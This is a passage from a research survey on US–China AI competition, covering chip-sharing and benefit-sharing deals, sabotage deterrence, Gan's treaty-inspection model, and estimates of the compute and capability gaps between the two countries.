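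In each extension, only one side lacks information about the other, so neither covers the case where two states suspect each other. Stafford and Trager also accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, which they think hiring and purchases would probably reveal.

Paying the follower money can also work, but it fails in some cases where sharing technology succeeds. The leader's advantage grows while it pays, and once the advantage is large enough, the leader can stop paying without fear of a serious challenge. A follower that foresees this will start racing before then, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to punish a broken promise, but it also makes the follower dangerous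 if it cheats.

The history of nuclear technology offers some evidence on that danger. Countries without nuclear weapons refused to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 until it promised them civilian technology, and Stafford and Trager say this supports their model. They also cite studies finding that countries given civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. So the assistance did help some countries towards the weapons it was meant to prevent, but few of them built any. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

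### From knowledge to chips

Sharing compute differs from sharing discoveries in ways that affect the deal. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things a leader can share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and profits. The table adds research findings to this list and separates rented compute from chips sold outright.

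| What the leader shares | Cost to the leader's own supply | Can it stop or withdraw the gift? | Effect on the follower's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | None | Only future findings | Saves it from repeating the work |
| Access to finished models | Some compute to serve requests | Yes | Some help, including through distillation |
| Rented compute | The chips in use | Yes | Faster, unless the leader restricts the use |
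| Chips sold outright | The chips themselves | Only with a built-in lock | Faster for as long as the chips last |
| Money | None directly | Only future payments | Depends on what it can buy |

In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower does research at the same speed however much it receives, but chips would make it faster. Suppose that, in their example, a gift of chips raises the follower's chance of a discovery from 40 to 50 percent per period, and that the follower keeps the chips if the deal collapses. When it is two discoveries behind, the value of racing rises from −4.7 to 12.6, compared with −2.4 from the deal. It would then accept the deal only if it were at least ten discoveries behind. Even this calculation favors sharing, because it assumes the leader loses no speed by giving up the chips. Gan adds that growth in compute leaves a state less time to respond after it finds its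 rival cheating.

If the leader could switch the chips off, the follower's chance of a discovery would fall back to 40 percent as soon as it broke the deal, and the original bargain would hold again at a gap of two. The leader can come close to this by renting out compute in its own data centres. For chips that have left the country, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes hardware that needs periodic authorisation to keep working. Such a lock helps only if the leader notices the cheating in time and the follower cannot remove it.

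Stafford and Trager mention access to finished models only in passing, as another way to compensate a follower. Such access is more like a cash payment than a gift of knowledge, because the follower falls further behind while using it and the leader can eventually end it at little risk to itself. The comparison is weaker if the follower can keep up by distilling the leader's models.

Sharing chips may also bring a less careful developer to the frontier. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the follower never reaches the frontier, and both states are equally likely to cause accidents when they do research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one decides the outcome. By that reasoning, every additional state able to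 build superintelligence adds to the danger, even if most are careful.

It isn't obvious, however, whether the United States or China is less careful. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such a system would do what its makers intend. If they are right, keeping the chips in America would not by itself ensure that they are used cautiously. But if the United States shared its chips, it would remain at the frontier and China would join it. Sharing would make the world safer only if it changed how one of the two countries behaved.

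### A follower with nothing to lose

In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower can race or stay out, and they leave sabotage for future work. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on sabotage. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival would trust it to refrain. A rival that foresaw this would try to disable the leader's project first. It might start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. They expect the fear of such attacks to discourage bids for dominance, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

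The threat rests on a chain of assumptions. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks it into three steps and gives his own odds for each:

- **China expects American superintelligence to disempower it (70 percent).** Chinese leaders may doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, or trust their nuclear weapons to protect them.
- **If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).** It may instead fear retaliation, or count on catching up quickly.
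- **If so, the United States backs down (60 percent).** It might move its data centres underground and continue, or take the threat for a bluff.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage slows AI in this way. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether a government would attack a rival to stop its AI work. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and governments might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large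 share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

A frightened rival could also do harm without attacking. In AI Frontiers, Brundage and Werner warn that if the Chinese government saw American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety or merge China's AI companies into one national champion. They think it could also build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. A leader that frightens its rival may therefore lose part of its compute advantage.

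### Would sharing calm the fear?

Delaney's analysis contains the best argument for sharing compute in particular. He writes that the size of the capability gap is what threatens China. If Chinese systems remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its independence and has little reason to attack. But copying or stealing American models might not be enough to keep China close, because it would have fewer chips to run them on, so on this view a follower also needs hardware to feel safe.

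Sharing compute in a way that protects the leader would not reassure the follower. A leader worried about cheating wants to be able to switch off the chips it shares, but a follower worried about domination gets no comfort from chips that its rival could switch off on the day it achieves superintelligence. To reassure the follower, the leader would have to give up control of the hardware, and it would then face the much faster competitor of the earlier example. The leader might even consider a preventive attack itself.

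Promises cannot easily close this gap. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its word because the follower could otherwise return to the race, but that threat disappears once the breakthrough is made. Their deal also allows the leader to keep its final discovery to itself. Delaney likewise finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once no one could challenge it. He raises the possibility of training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and of blocking any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. China would need a way to verify the safeguard, and Washington may not want to accept such a limit.

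Hendrycks and colleagues offer a way to restrain the leader without giving the follower more chips. If the follower can disable the leader's data centres, it has some protection against domination however few chips it owns. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have weak security. They propose that states leave AI projects open to sabotage, agree on inspections and talk regularly about which steps would provoke an attack. They most want to deter fully automated AI research.

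Critics doubt that this would be stable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections this would take months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, object that the threat may not deter, because a state that stops its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

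Rehman's objection is also a reason to share something. If the leader loses as much by obeying the threat as by defying it, it needs a reward for stopping, and so does a follower that gives up its own programme. Hendrycks and colleagues end by suggesting negotiated benefit-sharing. The benefits need not include chips, and a follower that can still sabotage the leader has a way to enforce the bargain. The drawback is that each superpower would deliberately leave its most valuable machines open to attack by the other.

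Restraint could provide some of the same reassurance as sharing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a state that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, though they take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race anyway. A leader's pause also narrows the gap without transferring any hardware. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, lasting joint restraint begins once the two sides are level. A gift of chips would make them level sooner, but a pause would also close the gap and would leave safety research more time to catch up.

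### Sharing safety knowledge

Knowledge of how to keep AI under control is the least objectionable thing a leading power could share with a rival. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the leader benefits if the rival uses that knowledge. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing safety methods would also signal that a country does not intend to race.

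Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that the risk of cooperating depends on the area of research, including how far joint work would advance dangerous capabilities. Sharing safety knowledge also does little to ease the follower's deeper fear of the leader's power. Even if China knew every American safety method, it would still have a fraction of America's chips, and it might worry more about a superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington than about one that did not.

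## Models of how the size of the lead affects an agreement

The deals in the last section keep the follower out of the race by rewarding it. A treaty under which both sides pause depends more on time. If one side secretly resumes capability research, the other must detect this and restart its own programme before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out the length of this response window, how it changes during a pause, and whether the two countries would gain enough to justify the necessary inspections. The window depends partly on the follower's compute, so the model can also help decide whether a leader should share its chips.

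### Why a six-month lead can buy a year

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G to the leader each month. The follower's total speed is a + δG.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month. The follower advances 16.7 points a month, so at that speed it is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. After six months it is still 31 points behind and advancing only 7.5 points a month. It needs another six months to catch up.

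In general, a follower catches up with a stopped leader after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. This is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the raw lead. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the raw lead. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress when the leader stops, the follower takes 8.3 months to close a six-month raw lead. If it supplies four-fifths, the follower takes 12 months.

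The 12 months is an input to Gan's model. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the longer catch-up time to how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan uses these figures to infer the share of progress that must come from diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. The share is 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight. In the full model, where better AI also speeds up research, it is 81 percent for a six-month lead.

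A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. In Gan's model, the leader spends half its compute on capability research at full speed, but it would need to spend only about 0.86 percent of its compute to keep the follower from ever overtaking it, because the follower's research is so slow. If it spends only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Staying barely ahead gives little security, though, because a smaller lead gives the leader less time if it ever needs to stop completely.

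### What the inspections have to achieve

Gan's treaty game starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of the resulting world at 4. It expects to get half of that control unless one country races alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

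| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A treaty adds inspections. Their intensity, m, is the monthly rate at which they would expose a breakout, and they reduce each country's payoff by 27m. If the response window is w months, inspectors catch a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

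An agreement has to deter cheating and be worth joining. To deter cheating, it must make cheating worth no more than the 2.5 a country gets by complying, which requires mw to be at least ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. A country will join only if the burden of inspections is no more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

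With a 12-month window, the treaty passes easily. The cheapest inspections that deter cheating would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, and would take 31 months on average to find one. They still deter cheating because a country that cheats gives up a good outcome for a gamble. That might not reassure a government, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even the most expensive inspections both countries would accept would catch only 49 percent of breakouts in time. Signing the treaty also doesn't rule out a race, because each country still does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

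### Why the window shrinks

Both countries stop capability research during the pause but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats a year into the pause faces the same gap as on the first day but has twice the capacity to close it.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Inspections needed (m) | Payoff after paying for them |
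|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, each country would do better by racing than by keeping the treaty. By month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from a race. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would miss this change, because the gap between those models is the same as when the pause began.

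The date moves forward to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months. If inspections cost half as much, the treaty lasts until at least month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If the follower has to match the leader's safety research and this is verified, cooperation becomes more valuable to both, and the treaty lasts until month 25.5.

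Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but a treaty could also freeze the follower's stock of chips. This would keep the window from shrinking, because only compute growth shortens the follower's catch-up time during the pause. A long agreement such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which involves a five-year pause, would probably need something like this.

### What sharing chips does to the window

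Gan also considers followers with more compute while keeping the raw lead at six months. The table converts their research capacity into compute by squaring it, because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Treaty lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
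| 2% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | never starts |

More compute for the follower makes the treaty harder to sustain in every row. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from growing compute. If it has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example.

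The main example may underestimate how much AI research China can do. It assumes the follower does as much research of its own as 2 percent of the leader's compute would allow, whereas IFP's estimate of a ten-to-one American compute advantage implies 10 percent. At 10 percent, the catch-up time would be between 7.6 and 9.1 months, and the treaty would end somewhere between months 2.5 and 8. Either Chinese developers get much less research out of their chips than American ones do, for example because the chips are spread over many firms, or the example's one-year catch-up time is too long.

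In the chip sale from the first section, a leader with 100 units of compute sells 30 to a follower with 10. The follower then has 40 percent of the compute the leader had when it built its lead. By Gan's formula, the follower would catch up in 6.6 months even if diffusion stopped completely, slightly less than the 6.89 months the treaty needs. The sale would therefore prevent an agreement that was possible before it, unless it changed something else.

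Cheaper inspections could make up for the sale. At half the baseline cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so a treaty could start even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader and caught up in 4.4 months. But by the same formula, the treaty would last only about five months. A longer raw lead would also help. At the baseline cost without diffusion, a leader needs to be 4.9 months ahead of a follower with a quarter of its compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half, and 11.6 months ahead of one with the same amount.

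If the two countries are level in capability as well as compute, a country that breaks out of the treaty takes the lead immediately. Whether a treaty can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no treaty can start at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, a treaty can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

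### What the follower expects from a race

So far both countries have expected half of the control if they race. A leader with a head start would probably expect more, and this gives the follower less reason to sign. Suppose the leader expects 60 percent and the follower 40 percent. For the follower, survival and its share of control are together worth 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.6, and its payoffs become:

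- **Both pause:** C = 0.9 × 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.14
- **Both race:** R = 0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76
- **It races alone:** T = 3.2, as before

The follower now gains only 1.38 by avoiding a race, so it will accept fewer inspections. It also has more to gain by cheating, so more inspections are needed to deter it. The critical window rises to ln(2.44/1.38) × 27/1.38, or 11.15 months. The follower still needs 12 months to catch up, which is longer than the window, so the treaty starts, but it ends at month 2.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the treaty ends at month 10.8.

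This is the model's best argument for sharing. More chips would let the follower catch up sooner, but they might also improve its prospects in a race and so shorten the window the treaty needs. Gan does not link the two effects, and the result depends on which is stronger. Suppose a gift of chips takes the follower from 2 to 7 percent of the leader's compute. If its expected share of control rises from 40 to 50 percent, the treaty lasts until month 8.0 instead of 2.9. If it rises only to 45 percent, the treaty collapses within about a month. A larger gift, to 18 percent of the leader's compute, would end the treaty at month 2.5 even if the expected shares of control were equal. So a small gift might help if it greatly changed the follower's expectations, but a large one would not.

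Promising the follower a larger share of control could do more to sustain a treaty than giving it chips. Suppose the follower expects only 40 percent of the control in a race, but the treaty guarantees it half, or benefits of equal value, for as long as both sides pause. Gan does not consider this case, but the same formulas give a critical window of about 7.2 months and a treaty that lasts until about month 17. The follower's catch-up time does not change because it receives no hardware. However, as Delaney noted, the follower has to believe the leader will keep its promise when no one can force it to.

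The payoffs also stop forming a prisoner's dilemma when the countries are very unequal. A follower that expects less than a third of the control would rather wait than race, so Gan's conditions do not apply. A leader with ten times the compute has a 76 percent chance of winning, according to the rough conversion in the section on unilateral pauses. If control is divided in the same proportion, the follower would expect only 24 percent, and the United States and China are already too unequal for the conditions to apply.

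The model also leaves out much of the follower's fear of the leader. Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and in the main example this response time stays the same as compute grows. If the leader's secret programme also speeds up, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the treaty ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. A follower with few chips might have even less time.

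### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The catastrophe risks in the game are much lower than in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper. In that scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A country developing it alone runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A race between two countries raises the risk to 80 percent, and a 36-month joint pause lowers the risk to 2.3 percent.

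With those risks in the game, the leader would no longer respond to a breakout, because joining such a dangerous race would be worse than letting the follower go ahead alone. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the treaty then lasts until month 10.4. If the 75 percent risk is reduced to 25 percent, the leader would respond from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the treaty lasts only until month 0.1. By contrast, doubling the 18-month period moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

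The follower's breakout also may not be decisive. Gan counts a breakout as successful when the follower passes the leader's frozen capability. But in the same scenario, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower raced would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses all human scientists, in month 39.6, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is in front, and its own research is slow. The treaty therefore needs protecting only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for an attack. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader has much more time than the model implies.

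The dates are therefore best read as illustrations. The finding that a follower with more compute leaves less time to respond is more reliable, because it follows from how research works in the model rather than from the values assigned to survival and control.

### Ways to lengthen the lead

A leader can also try to lengthen the follower's catch-up time. The table shows how three measures affect the catch-up time, and how likely a global catastrophe is if the leader then pauses alone for as long as it can without being overtaken.

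| Measure | Catch-up time (months) | Risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 | 18% |

The second and third rows represent restrictions on hardware, and the last represents better protection of algorithms and models. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, more than twice the 1.3 months from halving the growth of research capacity, largely because Gan's follower gets most of its progress from the leader. Restricting chips would do more against a follower that relied mainly on its own research. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these measures.

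Some limits on domestic AI development can make the world less safe in this model. The AI Futures Project suggests several limits, including a cap on companies' monthly risk and a rule that they may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, for AI research. It prefers the risk cap in principle, partly because a cap can slow development most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous and extra time is most valuable. In Gan's simulations, the risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75 percent to 65 percent with the cap and to 68 percent with the rule on older models. But if the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent with the cap and to 87 percent with the rule. Both limits slow the leader late in its development, so the follower gets close when capabilities are highest, and the world faces two very dangerous programmes at once.

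A limit that spreads the delay more evenly works better. If the leader uses 5 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 percent. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it further, to 29 percent.

These comparisons assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. If the follower's programme instead remains dangerous until it finishes too, the full-speed race carries a 99 percent risk. The risk is also 99 percent under the risk cap and 97 percent under the rule on older models, so neither increases it. The 12-month pause lowers the risk to 94 percent, a much smaller benefit than under the first assumption. How much a leader can reduce the risk alone therefore depends on whether it could stop a careless follower after winning.

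### When rivals misjudge each other

In Gan's model, countries know exactly how far apart they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when they don't. In their model, whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. The parameter m (unrelated to Gan's m for inspections) measures decisiveness. A state whose capability, after subtracting what it gives up by taking precautions, is k higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)).

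In their main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous kind when m exceeds 6. When m is 6, a state that is ahead by a tenth of the cost of full precautions wins 65 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula, with m equal to 1/σ. Their two values of σ, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to m values of 10 and 5, one above 6 and one below. Nobody has estimated m for AI.

When capabilities are public, the risk is greatest when two states know they are close, but when capabilities are private, it comes mostly from states that believe they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up even though it was actually in the lead, and by 1961 it had about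 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Their example of the public case is the space race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the rivals were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt.

These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of gap and secrecy. The cases suggest that a large lead is most useful when both sides can see it. A leader that wanted to calm its rival, or to avoid being alarmed by it, might start by letting each side count the other's chips, which it could do without giving up any compute. That might backfire if a small lead would decide the race and the count showed that the two sides were nearly equal.

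Decisiveness may also increase over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily on the project and became less willing to delay for safety checks. If AI follows the same pattern, near parity would be safer now than when superintelligence looks close.

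### Is parity safer?

The models disagree about whether near-equal rivals are safer than unequal ones. Parity looks worst in models where each side chooses once and cannot react. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter enemies with exactly equal capabilities take no precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when capabilities are public, a race is most dangerous between equal rivals, though both are more careful if luck plays a part. Roussel and colleagues find that a wide gap makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower harder to persuade.

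Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* as finding that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder rivals. When the prize is large, the sharing deal modelled by Stafford and Trager works only if the gap is intermediate.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is the most favourable to parity, since lasting joint restraint begins once the two sides are level. In Gan's model, equal compute and capability make a treaty harder to sustain. The results differ because the models assume different gains from cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a side that cheats gains only a lasting lead that keeps its profits higher until disaster strikes, while in Gan's it can win control of the future before anyone stops it. Parity can work in both models if each side can detect a sprint early enough.

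For a leader deciding whether to share chips, this means that the speed of detection matters more than how equal the two sides are. Giving a follower more compute before good inspections exist creates the kind of parity that is dangerous in most of these models. Sharing would be less risky once inspections are fast and cheap. But if AI begins to automate its own research, a decisive lead might take weeks to build instead of months, and inspections that were once fast enough would then be too slow.

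## Measurements of the compute gap and what it buys

The models above take the size of the compute advantage as given. Estimates of the American advantage over China range from 3:1 to 12:1, depending largely on what the analyst counts. The lead in capability is only months. An essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the compute advantage matters more, so the United States has room to slow down.

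### Chips, computing power and smuggling

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1. In April 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The writer Dan Wang used roughly 7 to 1 in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, implies a much lower ratio of about 3 to 1. It forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and China would have 4.6 million.

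CSIS counted chips, while AI Frontiers weights each chip by its performance. About 1.9 million of the chips CSIS forecast for China were H20s and B20s, which Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At that ratio, 1.9 million H20s would have the processing power of about 300,000 H200s. Another 1.9 million chips in the forecast came from Huawei, whose best chip performs 60 percent as well as an H100. CSIS accepts that the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers.

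The CSIS forecast for Huawei in 2024 and 2025 also looks high. McGuire cites a US government estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 and treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. The sources disagree about the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025. AI Frontiers reports it as about 800,000 chips, while McGuire reports it as 200,000 to 300,000, limited by Huawei's shortage of advanced memory.

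CSIS left out smuggled chips because they were too hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them in two ways. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100 equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. Together they give a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's assumptions run from 10 to 80 percent.

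These figures allow a rough check on the 9 to 1 ratio. Epoch AI writes that 300,000 is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies 1.2 million H100 equivalents from those sources. It also puts 660,000 at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, or a total of about 22 million. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on US soil in May 2025. If the United States has the same share of the world's computing power, it has about 16.5 million H100 equivalents.

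| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | China's total | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 14 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 11 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

Doubt about smuggling alone is therefore enough to produce almost the whole spread between Wang's figure and the top of AI Frontiers' range.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because Chinese companies can generally rent American chips in data centres abroad, and neither CSIS nor Epoch AI includes those chips in China's total. Renting, like a sale, moves compute from one side to the other. If America owned 90 units and China 10, and Chinese developers rented 5 of the American units, the ratio of compute in use would fall from 9 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. Ownership is also a poor guide to whose models benefit. Bresnick (2026) points out in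 *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

### Why the gap could widen or close quickly

The 9 to 1 ratio describes the chips each country has accumulated over several years. The gap in new production is much larger. McGuire estimates that Huawei produced at most 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and expects 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those figures rest on the aggressive assumption about Huawei's output. With more ordinary assumptions, the figure is under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 that imply an American production advantage of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1.

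McGuire compares only two companies, leaving out the chips that Google designs for itself and those of smaller Chinese firms. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei. It calculates that Huawei's manufacturing partner could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon used in Huawei's AI chips) each year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, though these dies would still have to be made into finished chips. Epoch AI concludes that the gap will not close this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its published plans and Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

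If China had to rely on its own factories, the ratio would therefore rise well above 9 to 1 as older chips wore out. The increase depends on what the United States sells to China. IFP estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If it sold China the B30A, a China-specific version of a recent Nvidia chip, it would add less than four times as much as China. The difference between these two estimates is greater than analysts' disagreement about the current stock.

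### A capability lead of three to nine months

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by MeriTalk. By November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

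Most of the detailed measurements compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, with closed ones. China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared on October 23, 2026. An American model had first exceeded its score on Epoch AI's general capability index on April 23, exactly six months earlier, according to a forum user's reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

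The choice of tests can greatly change how far Chinese models appear to trail American ones. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to include more questions that developers cannot see in advance, along with real software engineering and scientific research tasks. Kimi had ranked fourth on the old version. In December it ranked twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The old tests may have made Chinese models look closer than they were on the long, difficult work that matters most for AI research.

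Open-weight comparisons are also an imperfect measure of the gap between countries. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far as China's Kimi, even though America leads overall. The comparisons understate China's position by leaving out Chinese models with private weights, and understate America's by leaving out American models still in internal use.

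They also can't show how a Chinese developer reached its score. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They argue that a leader considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be afterward. As in Gan's model, that depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

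### Parrack's case for pacing

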